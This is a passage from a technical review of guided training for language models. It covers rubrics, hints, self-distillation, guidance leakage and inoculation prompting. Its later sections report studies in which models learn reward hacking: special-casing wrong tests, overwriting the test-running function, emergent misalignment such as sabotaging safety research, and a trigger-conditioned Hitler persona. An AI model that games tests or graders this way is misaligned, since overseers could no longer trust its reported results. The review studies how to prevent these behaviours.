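Twenty steps of guidance gave half of the best gain. The exact stopping step doesn't seem to matter much, because the averages for steps 20, 40 and 100 are within half a point of one another and each result comes from a single training run. Keeping the guidance until the end of training almost eliminated the average gain, with the model scoring 2 points lower on HealthBench than with no guidance but 2 points higher on MedQA. Permanent guidance seems to have hurt the open-ended answers, which are the kind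 the criteria describe, while preserving most of the multiple-choice gain.

Cost is another reason to stop early. In the 4B writing run, a guided step took 6.9 minutes and an ordinary one 3.7.

A preliminary run for every model and subject is also expensive, so Hou and colleagues tried an automatic rule. Rewards are between 0 and 1, and guidance stops when the training reward is 0.1 above its starting value. A model that starts at 0.45 loses the criteria when it reaches 0.55. On Qwen3-4B, the rule did about as well as choosing the step by hand:

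| | Chosen by hand | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| CreativeWriting-V3 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| ResearchQA | 77.1 | 76.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.1 | 52.5 |

The only sizable difference is on GPQA-Diamond, the noisiest of the four benchmarks. The rule is convenient, but it measures how much the reward has risen, not whether the model still depends on the guidance. A model whose reward stalls at 0.08 above its starting value would keep its guidance indefinitely, which is the condition that hurt the health model. The researchers also chose the 0.1 threshold after looking at earlier runs, so it may need changing for other models.

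It is more realistic to withdraw the guidance when the gap between the model's performance with and without it levels off than to wait for the gap to close, which may never happen. Bi and colleagues tested checkpoints from a run that rewarded only correct final answers, with and without rubric criteria in the prompt. The model improved steadily during training, but the benefit of seeing the criteria stayed about the same. Some of the criteria state intermediate or final results, which a model can always use.

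### Hints that stop by themselves

Guidance can also end one question at a time. RGR-GRPO skips the guided revision once the model meets every criterion with an answer written without guidance, so the share of guided answers fell as the model improved. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.8 across the benchmarks with this check and 53.8 without it. The lower score is almost the same as the 53.7 that Bi and colleagues got by using the rubric only for grading.

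Methods that give hints only when every attempt in a group fails have the same safeguard, but it doesn't protect the model as a whole, because the model keeps failing the hardest questions and getting hints on them. *Teach to Learn* (September 2026) calls the result a "hinted reward shift", in which more and more of the learning comes from hinted attempts.

Suppose a batch has 128 questions, and the model makes eight attempts at each without a hint. Late in training, it gets every attempt right on 51 questions, has mixed results on another 51, and fails completely on 26. The questions with mixed results supply 408 useful attempts. The model then writes four hints for each failed question and makes eight attempts with each hint. If every set of eight has mixed results, this adds 832 useful attempts. Two-thirds of the useful attempts then come with a hint, although the model fails completely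 on only a fifth of the questions.

That would be harmless if practice with hints carried over fully to natural prompts, but the paper's nearly perpendicular updates suggest that much of it doesn't. The hinted attempts also had advantages at least as large as those of the natural attempts. This would explain why giving several hints per question backfired later in training.

The remedy, a method called HATCH (Hint-Annealed Self-Teaching), keeps the extra hints but turns down their influence. It multiplies the advantages of all hinted attempts by a weight:

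p = share of all-fail groups / (share of all-fail groups + share of mixed groups)

weight = κ × p^γ, limited to between 0 and 1

Both shares are running averages over recent batches and count only natural attempts. The constant κ sets the overall strength, and γ sets how sharply the weight falls. Of the three values tried for γ, 5 worked best. If κ is 1, for example, the weight is 0.59 when all-fail groups outnumber mixed ones nine to one, and 0.03 when the two are equally common. In the batch above, the weight would be about 0.004, so the 832 hinted attempts would have almost no effect.

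The formula ignores questions that the model always gets right, so withdrawal under this rule may not be permanent. If the model ends up fully solving most questions and only a few hard ones are left, all-fail groups can again outnumber mixed ones, and the weight goes back up.

*Teach to Learn* compares this weight with simpler ones on Qwen3-8B. The scores are averages over nine mathematics benchmarks, without hints:

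| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0 |
| GRPO without hints | 47.6 |
| HATCH, fixed weight | 45.0 |
| HATCH, weight reduced in a straight line | 48.3 |
| HATCH, weight reduced exponentially in stages | 51.3 |
| HATCH, weight set by the formula | 53.8 |

HATCH with a fixed weight did worse than GRPO with no hints, even though it gave hints only on questions the model had failed. Reducing the weight over time made up the loss, and tying it to the model's own results scored 2.5 points higher than the best preset schedule. The paper doesn't test a sigmoid schedule, so this isn't a direct comparison with RuscaRL's approach. HiLL has no such weight and keeps only the best of its four hinted groups. It scored 49.4, better than GRPO, so hinted practice without annealing isn't always harmful, though the harm seems to grow with the amount of hinted practice.

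### Signs of dependence in the training curves

A single reward curve that averages guided and natural answers can mislead. For example, a run might start at 0.40 on natural prompts, climb to 0.75 with guidance, and drop to 0.50 when the guidance ends. Despite the drop, the model is 0.10 better than when it started. Judging whether the guidance was worthwhile requires comparing this result with a run trained without it. The guidance helped if that run has reached 0.45 by the same step, and did harm if it has reached 0.60.

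Plotting the rewards for guided and natural answers separately gives an earlier warning. If the guided reward rises while the natural reward stays flat, the model is learning mainly to use the help. In RuscaRL, this check requires no extra rollouts, because the eighth rollout in each group never has any criteria in its prompt. For hints, the equivalent measure is the share of questions on which every natural attempt fails. If that share stops falling while hinted attempts keep improving, the model is no longer learning to do without the hints.

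Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, is harder to interpret. It normally falls during reinforcement learning as the model settles on certain kinds of answers, but guidance often raises it. In RISE-RL's 14B writing run, entropy rose from 0.9 to 3.5, then fell after the guidance ended while benchmark scores kept rising. When the guidance was permanent, entropy stayed high and erratic, and the writing score ended 2.8 points below its peak. A temporary rise is therefore normal, but entropy that stays high late in training is a reason for concern.

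However, the reward can collapse even when entropy stays steady. In the reproduction of RuscaRL, it collapsed in both the 4B writing run, where entropy rose sharply, and the 14B chat run, where entropy stayed near its starting level. Only the writing model kept almost none of the usual gain, so a sharp rise might be the worse sign, but two runs are too few to tell.

A developer who saves the checkpoint with the highest training reward would often keep one from the guided phase, just before the reward drops. *Teach to Learn* avoids this by choosing the checkpoint with the best accuracy on 200 held-out problems, attempted without hints.

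## Giving the guidance to a teacher copy instead

Developers have to withdraw guidance only if the model trains with it in the prompt. They can instead give the guidance to a second copy of the model, called the teacher. The first copy, the student, answers the prompt without guidance, and the teacher then receives the guidance and the student's answer. At each position in that answer, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, without writing any text itself. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

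Giving the guidance to a teacher copy produces a signal for every token even when every answer is wrong, so it works on questions where GRPO provides no signal. The guidance is never in the student's prompt, so the student can't come to depend on having it there, but it can learn to write as if the guidance were there.

### From context distillation to self-distillation

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, place this approach in a line of work called context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if its prompt still contained text that has been removed. In a 2022 version by Snell and colleagues, the model answers with the extra text in its prompt, then learns to imitate those answers without it.

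A student trained by imitation practises only on continuing good answers, so it drifts once its own answer has gone wrong. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation for mathematics, describes this weakness. On-policy distillation avoids it by having the student write the answers while a larger model scores each token.

In 2026, Zhao and colleagues introduced On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), which replaces the larger teacher model with a copy of the student that is also given a reference solution. Hübotter and colleagues independently gave the copy feedback instead, such as the error message from running a program. In both methods, the teacher has more information than the student but is no more capable.

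### A teacher with the rubric

Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, give the teacher a rubric. One training step of their method, RGSD, goes like this:

1. The student writes one answer to the natural prompt.
2. The teacher, a copy of the model frozen at its starting weights, gets the question, the list of criteria and an instruction to address them without referring to them, much like RuscaRL's.
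3. At every position in the student's answer, the teacher computes its probabilities for the next token.
4. A loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and the update changes the student's weights to reduce it.

This method uses no grader. The teacher's prompt also leaves out how many points each criterion is worth, so the student can't learn the weights from it.

The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It takes the midpoint between the two distributions, measures the KL divergence of each from that midpoint, and averages the two. Suppose the student has begun its reply to the person who can't keep food down with "This could be a stomach infection." The rubric asks for more context, so the teacher leans toward a question. With invented probabilities:

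| Next word | Student | Teacher | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Drink" | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.010 |
| "Have" (as in "Have you had a fever?") | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.013 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The update makes "Have" more likely and "Drink" less likely. GRPO could reinforce the question only if one of the student's answers happened to include it.

RGSD clips the loss at 0.05. According to Robert and Qader, the original OPSD applies the cap to each word separately to stop a few words from dominating. If RGSD does the same, a word with a probability of 0.8 under the student and 0.2 under the teacher would contribute 0.096, exceeding the cap. Once capped, its contribution would no longer change with the student's probability, so the word would add nothing to the gradient. The cap can therefore block strong, useful corrections as well as odd stylistic preferences.

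### Scores and cost against GRPO

Rezaei and colleagues compared RGSD with GRPO using rubric reward alone. They trained separate models on medical and science questions from RubricHub. GPT-4o mini graded the answers during GRPO training, and GPT-5.4 graded all test answers. The table gives the points each method gained over the untrained model on natural prompts.

| GRPO / RGSD | RubricHub medical | HealthBench | RubricHub science | ResearchQA |
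|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.6 / 8.0 | 4.7 / 4.3 | 2.5 / 2.4 | 11.3 / 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.4 / 11.9 | 9.4 / 6.6 | 3.9 / 3.5 | 9.7 / 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 5.3 / 7.5 | 3.4 / 0.0 | 3.4 / 3.8 | 1.5 / 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 4.0 / 7.9 | 1.8 / 2.6 | 1.7 / 4.3 | 1.7 / 3.2 |

The average gains are close, at 5.9 and 6.1 points on medical tests and 4.5 and 4.9 on science, and Rezaei and colleagues call the result parity. But GRPO gained more in seven of eight comparisons on the older Qwen2.5 models, while RGSD gained more in seven of eight on the Qwen3 models, which reason at length before answering. Most of these results come from single training runs.

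With a better training grader, gpt-oss-120b, GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B scored about the same as RGSD on RubricHub's medical questions (36.7 versus 36.8) and higher on science (39.2 versus 35.9).

RGSD's clearest advantage is that it needs no grading. GRPO sampled 16 answers per question in each of five passes through the data, which came to about a million grader calls for the medical model and 1.6 million for the science model. RGSD sampled one answer per question per pass. A single RGSD update isn't necessarily faster, though, because the teacher has to process each answer too. Robert and Qader cite a measurement on Qwen3-8B in which an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step took 11.2. That measurement was on mathematics, where checking an answer takes almost no time, so the comparison could be quite different when answers are graded with rubrics.

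### How much of the rubric's help remains

Before training, putting the rubric in the prompt raised the four models' scores by 43 to 46 points on medical questions and 31 to 35 on science. RGSD's gains on natural prompts were about a fifth as large for medicine and a ninth as large for science. These fractions are rough because the two measurements used different graders and questions.

The student probably can't keep most of the guidance, because much of it consists of answers to specific questions, as with RGR-GRPO's factual criteria. One training question asks which disease a long-term lack of vitamin B1 causes, and one of its highest-weighted criteria is that the response names beriberi. That criterion helps the teacher answer this question, but it doesn't help the student answer one about vitamin C. The student can keep more general habits, such as asking for context or covering more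 of the subject.

Some of the gain may come from the teacher's prompt asking for a "thorough response", since a student could pick up thoroughness from that instruction without the rubric. When the researchers replaced the rubric in the prompt with an answer written using it, scores fell by 2 to 3 points, so the list of criteria does seem to matter. But both prompts asked for a thorough answer, so the comparison doesn't show how much that instruction contributes. Robert and Qader recommend testing such methods with random guidance, which here would mean giving the teacher the rubric for a different question.

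More thorough answers also contained more errors. Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract the medical claims from Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 300 HealthBench questions and check them against its own knowledge. Its average counts per answer at the last checkpoint they audited were:

| | Correct claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.0 | 4.8 |
| GRPO | 21.1 | 17.3 |
| RGSD | 16.8 | 9.1 |

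GRPO added more false claims than correct ones, while RGSD added slightly more correct claims than false ones. The checker counted oversimplified claims and missing caveats as false and had no web access, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the totals. RGSD also seems to pick up a tendency to add false claims, though a milder one than GRPO's.

### Text that makes sense only with the guidance

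The teacher's probabilities depend on everything in its prompt, including the presence of guidance. After a few sentences of reasoning, it may give a high probability to phrases such as "criterion 4 also requires" or "the reference solution uses", which are sensible continuations for a model that has read the criteria or the solution. It is leakage if the student, which has seen neither, learns to write these phrases.

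Rezaei and colleagues put a rubric in the prompt of Qwen3 models and instructed them not to refer to it. Across 4,000 medical answers per model, the reasoning before the answer still mentioned the rubric in 70% of cases for the 4B model and 73% for the 8B, and in one case it went through 30 criteria by number. Without a rubric, such mentions were close to zero. These rates are for models that had the rubric in the prompt, not for the trained student. Because of these mentions, RGSD leaves the reasoning out of the loss and trains only on the final answer, which raised scores by 2 to 4 points.

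Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, found leakage in the student itself. After OPSD training with reference solutions, their model answered a statistics question by assuming a sample of nine prices, "given that the reference solution uses 9 values". Later it questioned its calculation because the reference solution supposedly differed. Its prompt contained no reference solution, but the model had learned to appeal to one, and this affected its reasoning as well as its wording. Over 100 training steps, leakage kept rising, while accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

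### Counting mentions of the guidance

Penaloza and colleagues trained models to handle customer service requests and plan trips by calling software tools, with guidance taken from a stronger model's successful attempts. They measured leakage by searching each message the models wrote for ten words and phrases, including "privileged information", "correct tool calls", "secret" and "hint".

They tried three kinds of guidance: tool calls with their arguments, tool names alone, and a hint the model wrote itself from the successful attempt. Mentions rose during training with all three, were most frequent with tool names, and started lowest with self-written hints. The plotted runs trained the model with the guidance in its prompt, so the rise shows that the habit grew when guidance was present, but it may not have grown in answers to natural prompts.

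The researchers also subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every mention. Task scores were nearly the same with and without this penalty, so you couldn't tell from a leaderboard score whether a model had the habit.

A keyword search can miss a lot. The phrase "reference solution" isn't on the list, so the search would have passed the statistics answer, and it would also pass reasoning that ticks off "criterion 4". More seriously, a model can rely on guidance without mentioning it. A customer service agent trained with the tool arguments might enter an order number that it never looked up. The search wouldn't catch this, and a customer could get a refund for someone else's order. It would be better to check whether each fact in the answer follows from the prompt and the earlier steps. The search also flags innocent uses of the listed words, such as a shopper's "secret" gift.

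### Why the student can't fully match the teacher

Yang and colleagues trace leakage to a mismatch in information. They prove that, averaged over possible guidance:

OPSD loss = distance from the average teacher + mutual information between the next token and the guidance

The mutual information measures how much the teacher's choice of token depends on which guidance it got. Suppose half of the reference solutions for quadratic equations use factoring and half use the quadratic formula. The teacher gives "Factor" a probability of 0.9 as the next word when it has a factoring solution, and 0.1 when it has a formula solution. Nothing in the student's input shows which solution the teacher has, so the student's loss is lowest when it gives "Factor" a probability of 0.5. No legitimate learning can remove the remaining loss of about 0.37.

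The leftover term is constant, so it doesn't change the average gradient, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. But each update pulls the student toward 0.9 or 0.1, and those pulls may not cancel out over a training run. Once the student is near the average teacher, these pulls make up most of the remaining training signal. Yang and colleagues argue that the model then starts to memorize which questions go with which solutions.

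This may explain the falling accuracy, but it doesn't explain the most obvious leakage, where the student refers to a solution it wasn't given. Suppose the teacher has a 5% chance of writing "the reference solution" at some point, whichever solution it has. The average teacher then has a 5% chance too, so the mutual information for that phrase is zero. A student that matched the average teacher perfectly, which is the ideal outcome in this theory, would also have a 5% chance of writing it.

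RGSD's medical scores on both Qwen2.5 models were still improving at the final checkpoint, after more than 400 steps, so decline isn't inevitable. The two experiments differ in model, task and guidance, and a rubric may leave more freedom than a worked solution.

### Letting guidance change only the size of an update

Yang and colleagues propose using the teacher differently. In their method, also called Self-Distilled RLVR, the reward decides whether to make a token more or less likely, and the teacher decides only by how much. Cai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *H2SD*, give the formula:

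token's advantage = A × [(1 − λ) + λ × clipped weight]

A is the answer's ordinary GRPO advantage, and λ sets the teacher's influence. If A is positive, the weight is the teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's. If A is negative, it is the student's probability divided by the teacher's. A correct answer therefore gets extra reinforcement on tokens that the teacher gives a higher probability than the student does, and a wrong answer gets extra punishment on tokens that the teacher gives a lower probability. The weight is always positive, so the reward determines the sign of each token's update.

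The method adjusts only tokens that the student wrote, which guards against some leakage. An untrained student almost never writes a phrase like "the reference solution", so the method has little chance to reinforce it. OPSD, by contrast, can raise the phrase's probability even if the student never writes it.

It doesn't rule out inheritance, though. Take eight answers, four correct and four wrong, with advantages of +1 and −1. Two of the correct answers and two of the wrong ones open with a heading, so the heading has nothing to do with being right. The teacher has a reference solution full of headings and gives one twice the probability that the student does. With λ at 1 and weights clipped to between 0.5 and 1.5, the updates to the opening token are:

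| | Two correct answers | Two wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1 each | −1 each | 0 |
| Self-Distilled RLVR | +1.5 each | −0.5 each | +2 |

GRPO doesn't change how often the heading appears, whereas Self-Distilled RLVR makes it more common. This difference comes only from the teacher's preference, which changes the sum of the updates without changing the sign of any single one. The claim about direction therefore holds for each token in each answer but not for the habit as a whole. So the method mainly keeps the student from picking up new habits, and it can still strengthen habits the student already has.

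It also gives up the benefit that made a teacher attractive for hard questions, because A is zero throughout an all-fail group.

Yang and colleagues report that the method had the highest average of those they compared on five benchmarks that combine images and text, 4.69 points above the untrained model. Cai, Ma and colleagues found that it did worse than GRPO on mathematics and three kinds of logic puzzle, averaging 35.8 against 36.6 with Qwen3-30B-A3B and 25.1 against 27.2 with Qwen3-14B. Their explanation is that changing the size of the penalties after a wrong answer doesn't show the model what to write instead. That is plausible, though they were testing a rival method.

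For correct answers, H2SD lets the teacher adjust only the size of the updates. For wrong answers, it trains the student to match a teacher that has a hint with the key steps and the final answer. H2SD averaged 50.1 and 36.5, with most of the gain on Sudoku and a maze puzzle. Groups in which every answer is wrong provide a training signal again, but matching the teacher directly can also reintroduce leakage.

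### What to show the teacher

A hint in the model's own prompt shouldn't reveal too much, but a teacher that only scores the model's output seems to work better with detailed guidance. Penaloza and colleagues tested both arrangements with the same guidance. In π-Distill, the model writes with the guidance in its prompt, and results generally got worse the more the guidance changed its behavior. In their version of OPSD, which adds the teacher's signal to an ordinary reward, only the teacher sees the guidance, and the most detailed kind, tool calls with arguments, usually worked best.

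This is probably because the student still attempts every step itself under OPSD, so detailed guidance makes the teacher's corrections more precise without taking away the student's practice. The exception was customer service with Qwen3-8B, where the most detailed guidance gave the worst result and also moved the teacher furthest from the student.

*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Zou, Penaloza and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 kinds and sources of guidance on text-based household tasks, everyday app tasks and customer service. Full records of a successful attempt generally worked better than shorter hints. For models that answer without long reasoning, adding tool outputs to the list of actions helped further. Hints with an analysis of mistakes and reusable strategies usually worked better than plain summaries.

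Which model wrote the guidance mattered most for hints. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the student, hints from GLM-5.2 beat hints from Qwen3.7-Plus by up to 36 points on the household tasks, while the gap for full records never exceeded 3.2 points. The student's own hints, written from a successful attempt, also helped on all three benchmarks.

More detailed guidance could hurt Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which reasons at length. Adding another model's reasoning to the record of actions and results lowered its scores on the household and app tasks. On customer service, even adding the tool results lowered its scores. It could already solve 88.9% of the customer service tasks within four tries, so guidance had little room to help and could disrupt an approach that already worked. Zou and colleagues also cite a finding by Kaur and colleagues that such training can penalize a reasoning model for stopping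 to reconsider. Robert and Qader report that reasoning models' performance in mathematics fell by up to 17%, and warn that overly informative guidance teaches shortcuts that won't be available later.

Choosing guidance by how much it raises the teacher's own success rate turned out to be unreliable. On the household tasks, a model with the full record could copy the final action and skip the steps before it. For two of the three students there, guidance that helped the teacher more tended to help the student less.

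Zou and colleagues get better predictions by looking at where the teacher differs from the student. Another model marks the steps at which failed attempts went wrong. At each marked step, the researchers measure how much less likely the guidance makes the tokens that the student wrote, then subtract the average for the same step across the student's attempts at that task. Say an agent refunds an order before checking it, and the guidance makes those tokens ten times less likely, which is a drop of about 2.3 in natural log probability. If the average drop at that step is 0.5, the guidance scores 1.8. A high score means that the guidance targets the mistake rather than making everything the student writes less likely.

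This score correlated positively with the student's results in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, though the correlations ranged from a negligible 0.10 to 0.94. Using the score to choose guidance for each task produced better students than choosing at random, especially when the options differed widely. The score depends on a judge that can recognize mistakes, so it requires some of the grading that self-distillation was meant to avoid, but this grading happens before training and on a small sample.

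## Whether unwanted traits survive when bad answers are filtered out

Instead of using a teacher copy, ICPO and RISE-RL train the model on its own guided answers, after filtering out the weak ones. But a filter like this removes a side effect of the guidance only if answers with that side effect fail more often:

share of kept answers with the trait = share before filtering × (pass rate of answers with the trait / overall pass rate)

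Suppose the model writes three clipped sentences in 60% of its answers when it is given the town exemplar, and in 5% when it isn't. If the clipped answers are correct as often as the others, 60% of the guided answers that remain after filtering out the wrong ones will still be clipped.

Filtering out answers that show the unwanted behavior itself seems safer. Researchers have tested this with prompts that ask for bad behavior, which makes the side effect easy to measure.

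### Learning to cheat from honest answers

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, studied reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. They used short programming problems with test cases in the prompt, and one test in each problem was wrong. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, and a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass that test only with a special case that returns the wrong answer. The experiment went like this:

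1. A system prompt (the developer's instructions, placed before the user's message) told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests "even if you must special-case your solution to pass incorrect tests". It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem and used another model to pick out the honest ones. They also checked by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 honest answers.
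3. They trained one copy of GPT-4o-mini to imitate these answers with the system prompt still in place, and another copy with the system prompt removed. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from a fixed set of answers, rather than reinforcement learning.

On new problems of the same kind, the copy trained with the system prompt hacked less than before. The copy trained without it hacked more, even though every answer it had imitated was honest.

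The answers included the model's reasoning. Half of the kept answers mentioned test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model noticed the error, considered adding a condition to work around it, and then wrote a correct program. The filter correctly kept that answer, but training on it without the system prompt teaches the model to think about special cases when the prompt doesn't mention them.

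The formula above shows how this reasoning can pass the filter. Suppose the system prompt leads the model to plan around the tests in half of its answers, and every hack starts with such a plan. Out of 100 answers, 28 are hacks. Removing them leaves 72 answers, and 22 of those (31%) still contain the plan.

Imitating these answers should therefore have two effects. The model plans around the tests about 31% of the time, and it carries out fewer of its plans. With invented numbers for the rest:

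| | Answers with the plan | Plans carried out | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that rarely hacks, before training | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Model that often hacks, before training | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Either model, after training | 31% | 25% | 8% |

Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers without the system prompt. Afterwards, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with, hacked less. But every model hacked more when trained without the system prompt than when trained with it.

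The transfer to other models also makes it unlikely that the whole effect is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data with no visible connection to it. Subliminal learning mostly happens between copies of the same model, though it may still contribute in GPT-4o-mini, where the effect was strongest.

The researchers also report that training on honest answers without the system prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks. A reader fairly objected that the all-hacks training set kept the system prompt, which weakens that set's effect. The experiment also didn't test training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, which would show whether the reasoning passes on the trait. It covers only this task and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why current commercial models hack.

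### Screening out hacks during reinforcement learning

The filter can also fall short in GRPO when no bad prompt is involved. *Steering RL Training*, a blog post comparing ways to prevent hacking, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flaw in the grading. The model could replace the function that ran the tests by writing its own version. It did this in 0.09% of answers before training. After 200 steps, it hacked in 79% of answers, and in another 14% it replaced the function even though its solution was correct.

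The researchers then removed every hack from training, using a detector that was always right. This eliminated nearly all hacking, with a final rate of 0.9%, but hacks and attempted hacks were both still rising slowly. An answer that replaced the tests and also solved the problem didn't count as a hack, so it could stay in training and earn a reward, and GRPO kept reinforcing the habit of replacing tests.

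Penalizing hacks instead of filtering them out kept the hacking rate near zero. Penalties had a larger advantage with unreliable detectors, where hacking rose above 20% in four filtering runs and one penalty run. Penalties slowed the learning of honest programming slightly more than filtering did.

Negative weights made the model worse in RISE-RL, probably because they penalized guided answers that the model rarely writes under the natural prompt. Qwen3-4B wrote its hacks in response to the same prompt it was trained on, so penalizing them made a common behavior rarer.

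### Asking for the fault during training

If removing a request for bad behavior from the prompts before training can teach a model that behavior, adding one might prevent the model from learning it. Two groups published this idea in October 2025, both calling it inoculation prompting. The developer leaves the flawed answers in the training data but adds a request for the flaw to each training prompt, then drops the request when the model is deployed. Both groups used supervised fine-tuning.

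In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With plain prompts, the model learned both habits. When every training prompt also included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English, often still in capitals. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, the model learned to write Spanish in normal letters.

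Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2-7B on programs that worked only for the test shown in the prompt. Adding a request for such programs to the training prompts made the model hack less and solve more problems when tested without the request. With two of the four requests, the model performed better than before training, even though every program it had imitated was a hack. It could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these programs.

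Giving the model an example of a hack worked about as well as the best written request. This is the closest these experiments come to the guidance in earlier sections. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write any C#, were much less effective, so changing the prompt between training and use isn't enough by itself.

The instruction's wording matters a lot. In another experiment, training Gemma 2B on conversations in which it praised users for correct math made it start agreeing with users who were wrong. The sentence "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this, but was far less effective with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Requests for praise made the model praise users less, but mostly failed to stop it from agreeing with wrong answers.

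### What the prompt already accounts for

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the effect as explaining away, meaning that the more the prompt accounts for a behavior, the less the model's weights have to change to produce it. The paper scores each answer by how much more likely the request makes it. This is the same measure as hint reliance, with a request in place of a hint. Training with the request in the prompt subtracts a multiple of this score from what the model would otherwise learn from the answer.

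In the simplest case, a model chooses between a clipped answer and a full one. When it is trained to imitate a clipped answer that it would have given with probability p, the gradient on that answer's score is 1 − p. If the town exemplar raises p from 0.05 to 0.90, the gradient is 0.10 with the exemplar in the prompt and 0.95, more than nine times as large, without it.

This suggests a general hypothesis that what a model learns under the guided prompt tends to keep depending on the guidance, while what it learns under the natural prompt becomes its default behavior. The hypothesis applies to useful skills as well as faults.

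Stated so broadly, the hypothesis is wrong, because Tan and colleagues' model kept writing in capitals without the request for Spanish, even though it had used them in training only in reply to that request. Only Spanish, the behavior that the prompt made more likely, failed to carry over. A hint that gives the factors of x² − 5x + 6 should therefore limit what the model retains about factoring, but not what it retains about reading off the roots. This would also explain how SAGE could compute its updates with the hint in the prompt and still improve the model's mathematics without hints, since its weaker hints leave most of the solution to the model.

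Tan and colleagues tested the explanation by creating the association themselves. They taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when the prompt said "You are Bob" and in capitals when it said "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to the training prompts suppressed the Spanish about as well as asking for Spanish directly. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect in the expected direction, and they don't know why it was weaker.

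Wichers and colleagues checked whether requests that produced more of the bad behavior before training also prevented more of it afterwards. The correlations were 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four tests. A fifth test couldn't be used because none of the requests made Qwen2-7B hack before training. Explaining away doesn't easily account for the requests that still worked in that test, or for the hack exemplar that worked in another model, Mixtral, even though it produced no hacking there before training.

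Part of the benefit may come from training under any fixed prompt, regardless of its content. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) attributes this explanation to Riché and Warncke. RuscaRL and RISE-RL introduce their criteria with the same wording each time. If Riché and Warncke are right, a model updated under such a prompt could tie some habits to the template, whatever the criteria are.

### Mixed results in reinforcement learning

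Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed set of answers, so changing the prompt changes only what the model learns from those answers. In reinforcement learning, the prompt can also change which answers the model writes. A prompt that asks for hacks may lead the model to find a loophole sooner and produce more hacks to learn from.

Changing the prompt only for the update avoids this. Wichers and colleagues describe sampling an answer under the ordinary prompt, then training on it as if the prompt had asked for the fault. Azarbal and colleagues worked on a version called recontextualization, which Tan and colleagues report could reduce the exploitation of flawed rewards. This prompt swap is the reverse of the one that taught GPT-4o-mini to hack. In that case, the answers were sampled under a prompt that encouraged hacking, and the model was then trained on them with an ordinary prompt.

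In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning on production coding tasks, mainly to prevent a different harm called emergent misalignment. A model that learns to hack can also start misbehaving in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When the system prompt presented hacking as acceptable, the models still hacked but didn't become broadly misaligned.

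Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this outside Anthropic in *Shallow Beliefs*, using GRPO on Llama-3.3-70B. They added the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" to the prompt. The model still learned to hack, but its scores on three tests of misalignment were close to those of models that had never learned to hack. Without the added sentence, hacking models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 over five runs.

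The same message worked in the training prompt, but not when the model learned it before reinforcement learning, from about 56,000 synthetic documents that described hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. After training on these documents, the model spoke well of hacking, even when challenged. But once it learned to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no protection.

Inoculation has worked less well in other studies. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. *Steering RL Training* tried to stop the hacking itself, but results varied greatly between runs. Some models hacked little when not asked to, while others learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that protected best against hacking also reduced the model's programming ability the most. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites another 2026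 study, by Wong and colleagues, that found only partial protection against hacking. The same paper notes that Anthropic's risk reports describe using the technique to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

The evidence in reinforcement learning is better for preventing a habit from spreading to other behavior than for preventing the habit itself. Preventing the habit matters more for rubrics and exemplars, because the worry is that the model will pick up the layout or tone itself.

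### When the trait comes back

A trait tied to a training prompt can return when a similar prompt appears. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary ones. Models trained with plain prompts gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those answers. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts brought this close to zero in most runs, as long as the sentence was absent at test time.

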